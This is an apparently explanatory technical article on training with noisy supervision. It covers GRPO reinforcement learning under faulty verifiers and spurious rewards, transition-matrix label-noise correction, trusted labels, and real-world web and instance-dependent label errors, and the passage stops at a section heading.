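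One objection is that the filter works only for someone who already knows a lot about the rule. If a researcher knows that the answer depends on waves, a direct search may find the rule without a neural network. The filter also improved networks trained on entirely clean labels, so besides removing memorised errors, it moves the weights closer to a solution the researchers already knew. Someone who didn't know the rule would see only a network that gave wrong answers, and the more general method of selecting neurons would recover less.

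Wang and colleagues suggest using statistics of the training data to work out which patterns to look for. They tested this on XOR applied to pairs of numbers from 0 to 63, where the theory predicts patterns other than cosine waves, and found the predicted patterns in the trained weights. But they derived the prediction from the correct XOR table, so the test doesn't show that someone with only noisy labels could derive it.

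The unfiltered networks had not learned the rule by the usual measure, accuracy on new inputs, even though their weights contained most of what they needed to apply it. Doshi and colleagues' full inversion avoids this problem at lower noise, because with suitable weight decay the network's own output is correct without anyone having to know what the rule looks like.

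## Reinforcement learning when success is rare or wrongly scored

In the experiments on images and arithmetic, a dataset supplied an answer for every input. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes its own answers and learns only from the scores a verifier gives them. Chance can then obscure the rule, because the model may rarely produce a right answer and the verifier may score answers wrongly.

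### Learning from a group of attempts

Most recent experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares a model's answers to the same question. The model samples a group of G answers, and the verifier scores each one, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Each answer then gets an advantage:

A = (its score − the group's mean score) / (the group's standard deviation).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, without giving the model a worked solution. If one answer in eight is right, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the right answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38.

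If all eight answers in a group are wrong, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. With a success rate of s, the chance that a group of G answers contains at least one success is 1 − (1−s)^G.

| Success rate | Group of 8 | Group of 64 | Group of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 23% |

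Larger groups don't reduce the average number of answers needed per success. At a 1% success rate, 256 answers contain two or three successes on average, whether the model tries one question 256 times or 32 questions eight times each. Trying 32 questions gives a signal on about 2.5 of them. Spending all 256 answers on one question very likely gives a signal, but only on that question, so it makes most sense when questions are scarce.

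Increasing the group size doesn't help with a question the model never solves. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore sampled 16 answers to each question before training and kept only the questions the model got right between 1 and 15 times. They left their smaller models out of one set of graph puzzles because those models had no successes in 16 tries. This kind of filter also discards some questions that a model can occasionally solve, since a model with a 5% success rate fails 16 times in a row 44% of the time.

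### How far rare successes can take a model

Two models with the same low success rate can respond very differently to training. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained successive checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo-2, an open seven-billion-parameter model. Two checkpoints each solved 3.5% of the synthetic arithmetic problems before this training. When answers were scored correctly, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5%, and the best run from the other reached 55%. Mao and colleagues attribute the difference to what each checkpoint had learned from its earlier training on text.

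A model may also make progress on questions that rarely give it a signal by training on easier ones. Rahman and colleagues set aside science questions that two models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, had each solved once in 16 tries, or about 6% of the time. They trained each model on just eight other science questions. By the time the training scores levelled off, accuracy on the hard questions had risen by 6.4 percentage points for Qwen and 1.8 for Llama.

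### Why Youden's index sets the direction

Wrong scores can do more harm than missing ones, because they can reward wrong answers. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out when GRPO should still learn despite wrong scores. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability s, and the verifier accepts right answers at rate a and wrong ones at rate b. Youden's index is then J = a − b.

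The average score is

q = sa + (1−s)b = b + Js,

and its standard deviation is σ = √(q(1−q)). A right answer scores a on average and a wrong one scores b. In a large group, their average advantages are therefore (a−q)/σ and (b−q)/σ, and the difference is J/σ.

The remaining step converts this difference into a change in s. Let z be the log-odds of a right answer, so that s = 1/(1+e^(−z)). Training changes z in proportion to s(1−s) × J/σ, because the model has to produce both right and wrong answers for the scores to separate them. A small change in z then changes s by s(1−s) times as much. If c sets the size of the training steps,

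rate of change of s = c × (J/σ) × s²(1−s)².

When s is strictly between 0 and 1, every factor except J is positive, so J determines the direction:

- **J above zero:** the success rate rises towards 100%.
- **J at zero:** there is no average push, and the success rate drifts with the luck of the samples.
- **J below zero:** the success rate falls towards zero.

Symmetric flips at rate η give J = 1−2η, so learning stops at 50% wrong scores, as it does with two-class labels.

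If J is positive, noise changes the speed of learning but not the final result, which Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate". They estimate that training at J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as with perfect scores. (Their printed formula for the ratio of speeds has 1/J where the example requires J.) This conclusion assumes unlimited training and no penalty for moving away from the original model, although many training recipes include such a penalty. With a penalty, the success rate settles below 100%, at a level that depends on J.

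The formula treats each question separately, so a success rate of exactly zero never changes. It leaves out the kind of transfer between questions that Rahman and colleagues observed.

### Coding with a faulty verifier

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They used 10,239 training problems and groups of eight, checked each program against a set of tests, and then corrupted each result at random. The table shows the average accuracy of five runs on 594 new problems after 1,410 training steps. The model's accuracy before training was about 12.8%.

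| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Final accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The sign of J predicted the direction in every case. When training stopped, the noisy runs were still well behind. At J = 0.3, the model had improved less than half as much as it did with perfect scores. It is therefore unclear whether the final results would have been the same with longer training.

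At J = −0.1, accuracy fell almost to zero, a surprisingly large drop for an index only slightly below zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have written longer answers that exceeded the length limit. The training software scores such answers as zero, which would have lowered J further.

The two rows with J = 0.3 show that the kind of error matters too. Rad and colleagues link the better result for rejected right answers to their formulas for late training, but those formulas predict faster progress when the verifier never rejects a right answer. Early training gives a better explanation. At a success rate of 12.8%, J/σ is 2.3 times as large when all the errors are rejected right answers as when they are all accepted wrong ones. That ratio assumes very large groups, and a direct calculation for groups of eight gives only about 1.25.

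False acceptances do more damage when success is rare, because there are more wrong answers to accept. The next table applies the same reasoning to 10,000 answers with a 1% success rate. The last two columns show the average push towards right answers, relative to the push from a perfect verifier with the same group size.

| Verifier | Right answers rewarded | Wrong answers rewarded | Push, groups of 8 | Push, very large groups |
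|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Rejects 70% of right answers | 30 | 0 | 30% | 55% |
| Flips 35% of all scores | 65 | 3,465 | 22% | 6% |
| Accepts 70% of wrong answers | 100 | 6,930 | 23% | 7% |

The last three verifiers all have J = 0.3. When the verifier's only errors are rejections of correct answers, about 2% of groups of eight produce an update, but every rewarded answer is right. With symmetric flips, 97% of groups produce an update, but fewer than 2% of rewarded answers are right. The average update toward correct answers in groups of eight is only slightly weaker with symmetric flips, but random updates in other directions nearly hide it. The verifier that only rejects therefore has the same advantage that one-sided noise gives a learner who counts trials.

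### The dispute over noisy scores

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found that training can tolerate a good deal of random error. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and tested it on 90 others. Each program's score was the share of its three tests that it passed. With a chosen probability, they inverted all the test results for a group of 16 programs, making a new random draw each time the model returned to a problem.

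Inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage. If the probability of inversion is p, the expected advantage is therefore

(1−p)A + p(−A) = (1−2p)A,

which still points the right way when p is below one half. The model also saw each problem about 33 times, by a simple count from the batch size and number of steps. With 30% noise, a problem's scores would be right on about 23 of those visits.

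With clean scores, the average test score late in training was 89.0%. It stayed within one point of that at noise rates up to 20%, and was about two points lower at 30%. Each figure comes from only a few runs, and at 20% noise the confidence interval includes a loss of almost three points. The best score reached during training was 8 points lower at 40% noise than with clean scores, and 30 points lower at 50%. The model still improved at 50% noise, from 48.7% to a best score of 59.9%. One reason may be that the noise never altered the quarter-point reward penalty for failing to present an answer as code.

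Errors in individual scores did more harm than errors in whole groups. When Plesner and colleagues inverted the scores of 10% of programs separately, Qwen's best score fell from 90.0% to 86.4%, compared with 89.1% when they inverted whole groups. J is about the same in both cases, but whole-group errors preserve or reverse all the comparisons within a group, while separate errors can change some and leave others alone. For example, if all 16 programs in a group are wrong and the verifier accepts one, that program gets an advantage of 3.9. If all 16 scores are inverted together, they are still equal and the model learns nothing from them.

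An earlier result suggested that scores might hardly matter. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Accuracy rose by 29.1 points with correct rewards, 24.1 with rewards for matching incorrect labels, and 21.4 with random rewards.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) challenged the result for incorrect labels. Those labels were answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that did not match the answer key. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of them and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and for others the checking software had missed equivalent forms of the correct answer. After a fuller check with GPT-5 models and some manual inspection, they removed 16.4% of the dataset, which left 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

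They then trained the same model on the remaining problems. Compared with training on correct labels, accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on problems from two mathematics competitions, AIME and AMC. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from an average of 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

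The correct answers in the original dataset probably explain only part of the disagreement. Shao and colleagues found a 5-point gap on MATH-500 between correct and incorrect labels, and Zhu and Kang found a 9-point gap. If the score falls in proportion to the share of wrong labels, making the last 16.4% of labels wrong should lower it by about 1.6 points, less than the 4-point difference between the two gaps. This estimate is rough, and the two experiments also used different training runs.

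Models can also tolerate errors that aren't random. Rahman and colleagues replaced a share of the correct labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of labels replaced, most of the models tested performed about as well as with clean labels. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong labels, while Llama models got worse starting at 50%. Qwen models also got worse starting at 50% on graph puzzles, which are rare in the text used for pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text.

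### Random flips and fixed wrong answers

In *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reconcile the two positions by distinguishing two kinds of error. In their view, random flips mostly slow learning, while wrong labels drawn from the model's own mistakes lower accuracy. The formula for J helps test this explanation.

With random flips, every question has the same J of 1−2η, and no question pushes consistently towards a wrong answer. A fixed wrong label works differently. The verifier always rejects the right answer to that question and always accepts one particular wrong answer. If a share f of the model's wrong answers match the label, J is −f for that question, while correctly labelled questions keep a J of 1. With a share ρ of wrong labels, the average over all questions is

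J = 1 − ρ(1+f),

assuming the model makes mistakes in the same way on both kinds of question. Take ρ = 0.3 and f = 0.5. The average J is 0.55, higher than the 0.4 left by random flips at the same rate. But the average hides the fact that some questions teach the wrong answer at every visit. More training can make up for flips, but it only teaches the fixed errors more thoroughly.

At high noise rates, fixed errors can do less harm than random ones. Random flips at 50% leave J = 0 on every question. If half of the questions instead have fixed wrong labels, the other half are still scored perfectly. This fits Zhu and Kang's finding that training on only wrong labels lowered performance by less than 10 points on average, while Plesner and colleagues found a 30-point drop at 50% flips. The tasks and models differ, so the sizes of the drops aren't directly comparable, but "noise rate" clearly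 means something different in each study.

The effect of a fixed wrong label also depends on whether the model ever gives that answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label "active" if the model can produce it and "inactive" if it can't. With an inactive label, every answer the model gives scores zero, so it learns nothing from that question. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems with inactive labels. Its average accuracy on six tests rose from 24.8% before training to 44.5% with 10% of the labels wrong, 38.7% with 30% and 36.1% with 50%, which suggests that wrong labels can reduce the gain from training even when they never reward a mistake.

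Zhu and Kang found that random wrong answers were the worst condition they tested. When they replaced every label with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. GRPO's scaling may have contributed. A single accidental match in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.9, so even rare lucky guesses can produce large updates.

As in image training, a model can learn the shared pattern before the errors dominate. Yang and colleagues tracked a model's most common answer to each question during training with half of the labels wrong. Early on, this answer became more accurate on wrongly labelled questions at almost the same rate as on correctly labelled ones, because what the model learned from correct labels carried over to the other questions. Accuracy on the wrongly labelled questions fell behind later in training.

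The table brings the main results together. Losses are in percentage points relative to clean scores, except where the last column gives another comparison.

| Study | What goes wrong | Model and task | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | All scores in a group flip, redrawn at each visit | Qwen3 8B, code | Under 1 at 20%, about 2 at 30% |
| Plesner and colleagues | Each answer's score flips separately | Qwen3 8B, code | 3.6 at 10%, best score |
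| Rad and colleagues | Each answer's score errs separately | Qwen2.5-3B, code | 2.2 at J = 0.7, 4.8 to 6.2 at J = 0.3 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Fixed label, the model's commonest wrong answer | Qwen and Llama, several subjects | Little up to 30%, then depends on the model |
| Zhu and Kang | Fixed label, a wrong answer from the model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 1.5 at 10%, 9.8 at 100% |
| Yang and colleagues | Fixed label that the model never produces | Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 8.4 between 10% and 50% |

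Gupta and Joshi's explanation accounts for much, but not all, of the disagreement. Random errors in individual scores also lower performance by several points when training time is limited, and Rahman and colleagues found little harm from moderate numbers of the model's own mistakes. Part of the dispute is about what counts as a small loss. A team that expected collapse would see a drop of one or two points at 10% or 20% noise as evidence of tolerance, but a team with the resources to check its labels would see it as damage.

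The choice of model can matter as much as the kind of error. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues (2025) flipped the scores for 40% of questions and still raised Qwen2.5-7B's MATH-500 score from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, although J was still 0.4. In mathematics experiments by Rahman and colleagues, Llama's training scores rose almost equally fast at every noise level, which suggests that it was memorising whatever answers the labels rewarded.

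### New skills or old ones

Qwen's starting score of 4.82% may understate its mathematical ability, so its rise to over 70% may not be an example of learning from very rare successes. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much lower when questions were in the official chat format, which these base models had not learned to follow well. Training can then raise the score by teaching the model to present answers properly, without making it better at mathematics.

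Changing only the prompt can have almost as large an effect. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the *Spurious Rewards* team, an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that to support a claim of improved reasoning, the trained model should at least score higher than the original model does with a better prompt.

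Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data may also have included the MATH-500 test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that, given the first 60% of each problem, the model could complete the text for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also repeated the random-reward experiment and found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or harmed it.

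None of this explains why random rewards would bring out existing skills. Random rewards have J = 0, so on average they should not push the model towards right answers. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping, which limits how far one update can change the probability of an answer, favours habits the model already has, even when the scores carry no information. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, agree that clipping makes the model more certain of its answers but find that greater certainty alone doesn't improve accuracy. They propose that random rewards harm a stronger model less because it produces fewer wrong answers that the rewards could reinforce.

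Mao and colleagues tested that account by training two OLMo-2 checkpoints on identical answers with identical random rewards. The later checkpoint had already been trained on an extra five billion tokens of selected text. They ran each combination 16 times.

| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
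| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same answers, so the number of wrong answers rewarded by chance can't explain the difference between the checkpoints. The best results are less impressive than they look. Random rewards don't show which run went well, so finding the one that reached 80% requires checking the runs against correct answers. The average gain in that row was only 4.5 points.

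In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy never went above 23%. The model could not have learned mathematics from random tokens, so the training must have made it more likely to use what it already knew.

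Mao and colleagues found that checkpoints from late in OLMo-2's pretraining improved when trained with correct rewards but hardly improved with random ones. Earlier checkpoints barely improved with either.

Giving a model several tries at each problem also helps distinguish new learning from better use of old skills. If training only makes a model choose its best existing answer more often, the gain should shrink as the number of tries grows, because the original model will usually find that answer too. Zhu and Kang found this pattern with wrong labels. The trained model beat the original on the first try but solved up to 6.1% fewer problems when both had several tries. With correct labels, the trained model solved more problems than the original at every number of tries they tested. This is evidence that correct labels extended what the model could do, although a finite number of tries can't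 show that the original model could never have found an answer.

Pretraining can also determine whether a model learns from noisy scores. Rahman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Base on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on 43,500 fully worked solutions. Reinforcement learning then improved its accuracy on new problems even when 70% of the labels were wrong. With the same noisy labels, the standard instruction-tuned version did not improve, and neither did the base model trained on the worked solutions without the extra mathematical text.

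## Errors that are not random, and methods that correct them

If the reference answer to a question is wrong, a language model learns the same mistake each time it trains on that question. A classifier has the same problem when one wrong label is more common than the right one for a class. Suppose an annotator sorts equal numbers of cat, dog and rabbit photographs, labeling 60% of the cats "dog" and everything else correctly. Only 20% of the labels are wrong, far fewer than in most of the experiments above, but a network trained on them in the ordinary way will learn to label cats as dogs.

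More data makes this worse. "Dog" is the more common label about 75% of the time in a sample of 11 cat photographs, and 98% of the time in a sample of 101. With unlimited data, the ideal network gives every cat a 60% probability of being a dog, so it misclassifies them all. Rolnick and colleagues skewed their MNIST noise only until a wrong digit was as common as the right one, whereas in this example the wrong label is more common.

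However, dogs get the label "dog" every time and cats get it only 60% of the time, so a learner that knows the annotator's error rates can still tell them apart.

### Undoing a known error

A transition matrix describes those habits. Each row is a true class, each column is a recorded label, and each entry is the probability that an input of that class gets that label.

| True class | "cat" | "dog" | "rabbit" |
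|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Dog | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Rabbit | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The truth is recoverable if the matrix is invertible, which means that no row is a combination of the others. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, gave two ways to use a known matrix in training. In forward correction, the network outputs a probability p_i for each true class i, and the matrix T converts these into probabilities for the recorded labels:

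q_j = Σ_i p_i T_ij.

The loss is −log q_j, where j is the recorded label. In the example, q_cat = 0.4 p_cat and q_dog = 0.6 p_cat + p_dog. If the network gives a cat a 100% probability of being a cat, q is 40% "cat" and 60% "dog", which matches the proportions of the recorded labels, and the average loss is 0.673. If it predicts 40% cat and 60% dog, as it would after ordinary training, q is 16% "cat" and 84% "dog", and the loss rises to 0.838. Training therefore moves the network towards the right answer. The matrix is not needed after training, because p refers to the true classes. Patrini and colleagues proved that, for a flexible enough network and unlimited data, the corrected loss on noisy labels has the same minimum as the ordinary loss on clean ones.

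Backward correction changes the loss instead, using the inverse of the matrix. A "cat" label then costs 2.5 times the loss for "cat" minus 1.5 times the loss for "dog", while a "dog" label costs the usual amount. Over many cat photographs the average is

0.4 × (2.5 L_cat − 1.5 L_dog) + 0.6 L_dog = L_cat,

which is the loss that clean labels would give.

Both methods need more data when two rows of the matrix are nearly the same. Suppose the annotator also labels some dogs "cat". The next table shows how many labels it takes to tell whether a group of photographs is all cats or all dogs, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. The calculations are simple and assume the matrix is known.

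| Dogs labelled "cat" | Cats labelled "cat" | Gap | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 40 points | 6 |
| 20% | 40% | 20 points | 54 |
| 30% | 40% | 10 points | 240 |
| 39% | 40% | 1 point | 26,000 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | No number is enough |

"Dog" is the most common label for both animals in every row, so a majority vote would always fail. When the gap is small, the number of labels needed grows as the inverse square of the gap, as it does for symmetric noise near the chance level. At a gap of one point, backward correction multiplies the loss for "cat" by 61 and subtracts 60 times the loss for "dog", so small chance fluctuations in the labels become very large ones in the loss. Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing the matrix with one that assumes no errors, which makes training more stable but leaves some of the noise uncorrected. Forward correction avoids computing the inverse,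 but it can't recover information that the labels don't contain.

### When nobody knows the matrix

Patrini and colleagues tested forward correction by changing 60% of the labels in some classes to that of a similar class, such as threes to eights. They used the true matrix of label-change probabilities in some runs and an estimate from the noisy labels in others.

| Dataset | Clean labels | 60% moved, no correction | Known matrix | Estimated matrix |
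|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.9% | 53.0% | 97.3% | 64.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (32-layer network) | 90.1% | 53.6% | 87.6% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.5% | 17.1% | 68.4% | 15.9% |

Correcting with the known matrix removed almost all of the damage. Without correction, the networks roughly learned to reproduce the labels they were given. Always choosing the most common label for each class would give about 50% accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the errors affected half of the classes, and zero on CIFAR-100, where they affected every class.

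To estimate the matrix, Patrini and colleagues first trained a network on the noisy labels. For each class, they picked an image to which the network gave one of the highest probabilities of getting that label, assumed that the image belonged to the class, and used the network's probabilities for it as that class's row of the matrix. This works for the annotator who mislabels only cats, because the images most likely to get the label "cat" are cats, and their probabilities of 40% and 60% are the correct row.

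Estimating the matrix fails if the annotator confuses cats and dogs in both directions, 60% of the time each. The images most likely to be labeled "cat" are then dogs, so the estimate swaps the rows for the two classes. The CIFAR-10 experiment mislabeled cats and dogs in this way. Getting both classes wrong would limit accuracy to about 80%, close to the 77.6% in the table. In CIFAR-100, labels moved to the next class in a ring of five, so every row would be assigned to the wrong class. Patrini and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-100 also has too few images per class for a good estimate. That seems to matter too, because with only 20% of labels moved, too few to mix up the rows, accuracy was 64.2% with the estimated matrix and 68.1% with the known one.

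No estimator can tell which class is which from the noisy labels alone. Imagine one group of photographs with 40% "cat" labels and 60% "dog" labels, and another with the reverse. The first group could be cats with 60% errors or dogs with 40% errors, and the data would look the same. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) explains the general problem. The noisy labels determine only the product of the noise transition matrix and the true class probabilities, and different pairs can have the same product. A deterministic rule makes this easier, because the label probabilities for each input are then exactly one row of the matrix. With unlimited data and rows that all differ, a learner could find every row but not which class each one belongs to.

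To decide which name belongs to which class, researchers usually assume that each label is more common on its own class than on any other. The one-way cat example satisfies this assumption even though most cats have the wrong label. De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, and give what they believe are the first guarantees for a limited number of examples.

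They point out that, in the worst case, estimating probabilities for a single image takes a very large number of examples. With ten input features and probabilities that vary smoothly, the error can shrink as slowly as one over the twelfth root of the number of examples, so halving it can take about 4,000 times as much data. Their method instead selects a group of inputs that mostly have a given label and counts the labels in that group. The sampling error shrinks as one over the square root of the group's size. For three classes and 95% confidence, their bound limits the sampling error to about nine percentage points with 1,000 selected inputs and three with 10,000.

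The bound also includes an error from imperfect selection. This error is multiplied by 2/g, where g is the gap between a label's frequency on its own class and its frequency on the next most likely class. In the original cat example, the gap is 0.4, so the multiplier is 5. If the gap is 0.01, the multiplier is 200.

### What a few trusted labels add

A small set of correct labels makes it possible to estimate the error rates for each true class. In *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018) trained a network on the noisy labels, then averaged its output over the trusted images of each class. The average over the trusted cats, for example, estimates the probability that a cat is recorded as each class. They then trained a new network with forward correction on the noisy labels and the ordinary loss on the trusted ones. The estimate assumes that, once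 the image is known, the true class gives no further information about the recorded label. They proved that this always holds when the image determines the true class.

The table gives results with 5% trusted data (2,500 of 50,000 images). Each figure is roughly the average test error across eleven noise levels, from 0% to 100%.

| Data and noise | Trusted images only | No correction | Matrix from noisy labels | Matrix from trusted labels |
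|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, redrawn from all classes | 39.6% | 31.9% | 9.1% | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10, moved to one wrong class | 39.6% | 53.3% | 38.6% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-100, moved to one wrong class | 82.4% | 62.1% | 61.6% | 27.1% |

When the noise was uniform, trusted labels hardly improved on the matrix estimated from noisy labels, because the correct label was still the most common at every noise level below 100%. When all the errors went to one class, trusted labels cut the average error on CIFAR-10 from 38.6% to 6.6%. The 2,500 trusted images alone were far too few to learn the task, so most of the benefit came from making the other 47,500 labels usable. On CIFAR-100, using the true matrix instead of the estimate improved the result by only about one point.

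### Errors that depend on the input

So far every cat has had the same chance of getting the wrong label. Now suppose that the annotator always mislabels cats photographed from the side, which are 60% of the cats, and never mislabels the rest. The transition matrix is the same as before. But the side-on cats are now always labeled "dog", just as the dogs are, so the labels no longer contain the information needed to correct them. A network trained using forward correction with the right matrix will still classify them as dogs.

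*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* measures this kind of dependence as the squared distance between an input's label probabilities and the average for its class, averaged over all inputs. Among the cats, the result is zero for the annotator who mislabels cats at random and 0.48 for the one who mislabels only side-on cats.

The researchers altered CIFAR-10 images with effects such as blur, snow and low contrast, then used four image models to label them. All 45 settings gave a value above zero. With snow, 19.4% of the labels were wrong and the value was 0.127. If the image fully determined the label at that error rate, and each class had only one wrong label, the value would be about 0.31, so these errors were partly random and partly determined by the image. Strong pixel noise also led the models to mislabel images from many classes as "frog", and this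 kind of skew can make a wrong label the most common one.

Human labeling errors also depend on the input. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared human labels for CIFAR-100 with synthetic errors that depended only on the class. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the human errors were also independent of the image given its class, although a matrix of class-level error rates described them adequately for about 50 of the 100 classes.

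Language models' labeling errors are also spread less evenly across classes than most synthetic noise. In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025), Llama-3-70b labeled the semantic relationships in a set of texts. Its overall error rate was similar to that of the synthetic noise, but its accuracy varied more from class to class. This comparison shows that the errors depend on the class, but doesn't measure how much they depend on the individual text.

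*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) notes that a common method for generating synthetic input-dependent noise uses random directions in feature space to set how likely each wrong label is for an image. The resulting errors may therefore differ in kind from those of human experts.

### Corrections tested on realistic labels

Matrix correction helps much less on real errors than on synthetic ones. Patrini and colleagues also tested it on Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing pictures from online shops in 14 categories. They calculated the matrix from 50,000 pictures that have both a noisy label and a checked one, far more checked labels than Hendrycks and colleagues had on CIFAR-10. Even so, forward correction raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.8%. Training on the 50,000 checked labels alone gave 75.2%. Training on the noisy labels with forward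 correction and then on the checked ones gave 80.4%, so the noisy labels were still useful.

Some methods look for labels that seem wrong instead of using a matrix. In Co-Teaching, two networks train together, and each picks its low-loss examples for the other to train on. On the unaltered images with the labels from the snow setting, 19.4% of which were wrong, it reached 84.3% accuracy, compared with 78.9% for ordinary training. DivideMix, which treats examples with suspect labels as unlabelled, reached only 67.6%. The results were similar on an older benchmark whose labels came from deliberately poor models. With some of the stronger image effects, however, both methods failed in ways they did not on the older benchmark at similar error rates. An error rate and a good result on one kind of noise are therefore not enough to choose a correction method.

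Ignoring the noise can also work well. *Label Noise* proves that ordinary training is nearly optimal in the worst case if the learner knows nothing more about how the errors arise. In the same paper, a simple linear classifier, fitted without any noise correction to image features learned without labels, got the best result then reported on a set of human-labelled CIFAR images. The theorem is consistent with the results for a known matrix, because the matrix gives the learner extra knowledge about the errors.

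### Wrong labels from the web

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, ran the most direct comparison of real and synthetic errors. They used two image collections, Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 varied classes, and Stanford Cars, which has 196 models of car. They searched Google for the class names and paid three to five people to check each result, for 212,588 images in total. They then replaced a chosen share of the correctly labeled training images with mislabeled web images. For comparison, they changed the same share of the original labels to random wrong classes. The table shows the best accuracy during training for networks that started from random weights.

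| Wrong labels | Mini-ImageNet, synthetic | Mini-ImageNet, web | Stanford Cars, synthetic | Stanford Cars, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 70.9% | 90.5% | 90.8% |
| 20% | 63.0% | 68.3% | 69.9% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 52.9% | 60.9% | 14.6% | 70.6% |
| 60% | 44.6% | 57.6% | 9.1% | 66.2% |
| 80% | 25.9% | 48.8% | 3.1% | 43.3% |

At equal error rates, web errors did much less harm than random ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is because wrong web images resemble the right ones. Another reason is probably that many wrong web images show something outside the list of classes. A search for "ladybug" may return a fly, but Mini-ImageNet has no class for flies, so the mistake doesn't teach the network a wrong answer for any class in the test. A random error puts a real ladybug under another class's name, which teaches the network to misclassify ladybugs. The finding that web errors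 do less harm therefore doesn't extend to annotators who confuse two classes on the same list. Web data also contain some such errors. In *Understanding Deep Learning on Controlled Noisy Labels*, Jiang and Yang (2020) give the example of the Honda Civic and Honda Accord, which are easier to confuse from the side than from the front.

The 9.1% on Stanford Cars is also low partly because the network extracted little from its labels. By the mutual information formula, 8,144 labels with 60% random errors carry about as much information as 2,200 clean ones, or 11 per car model. With the same labels, a network already trained on ImageNet reached 47.5%.

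Web errors were harder to correct. The researchers' own method, MentorMix, gives less weight to examples with a high loss and blends pairs of images. At 50% noise on Mini-ImageNet, it raised the best accuracy by 16.3 points for synthetic errors but only 2.4 for web errors. Methods that use high loss to detect wrong labels will have more trouble with a web error, such as a fly labeled as a ladybug, than with a synthetic error, such as a ladybug labeled as a hot dog.

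Early stopping also helped less with web errors than with synthetic ones. On Stanford Cars with 50% synthetic errors, the accuracy of the network pretrained on ImageNet fell from a peak of 58.8% to 44.1% by the end of training. With web errors, it fell only from 78.4% to 76.7%.

### Doctors who disagree

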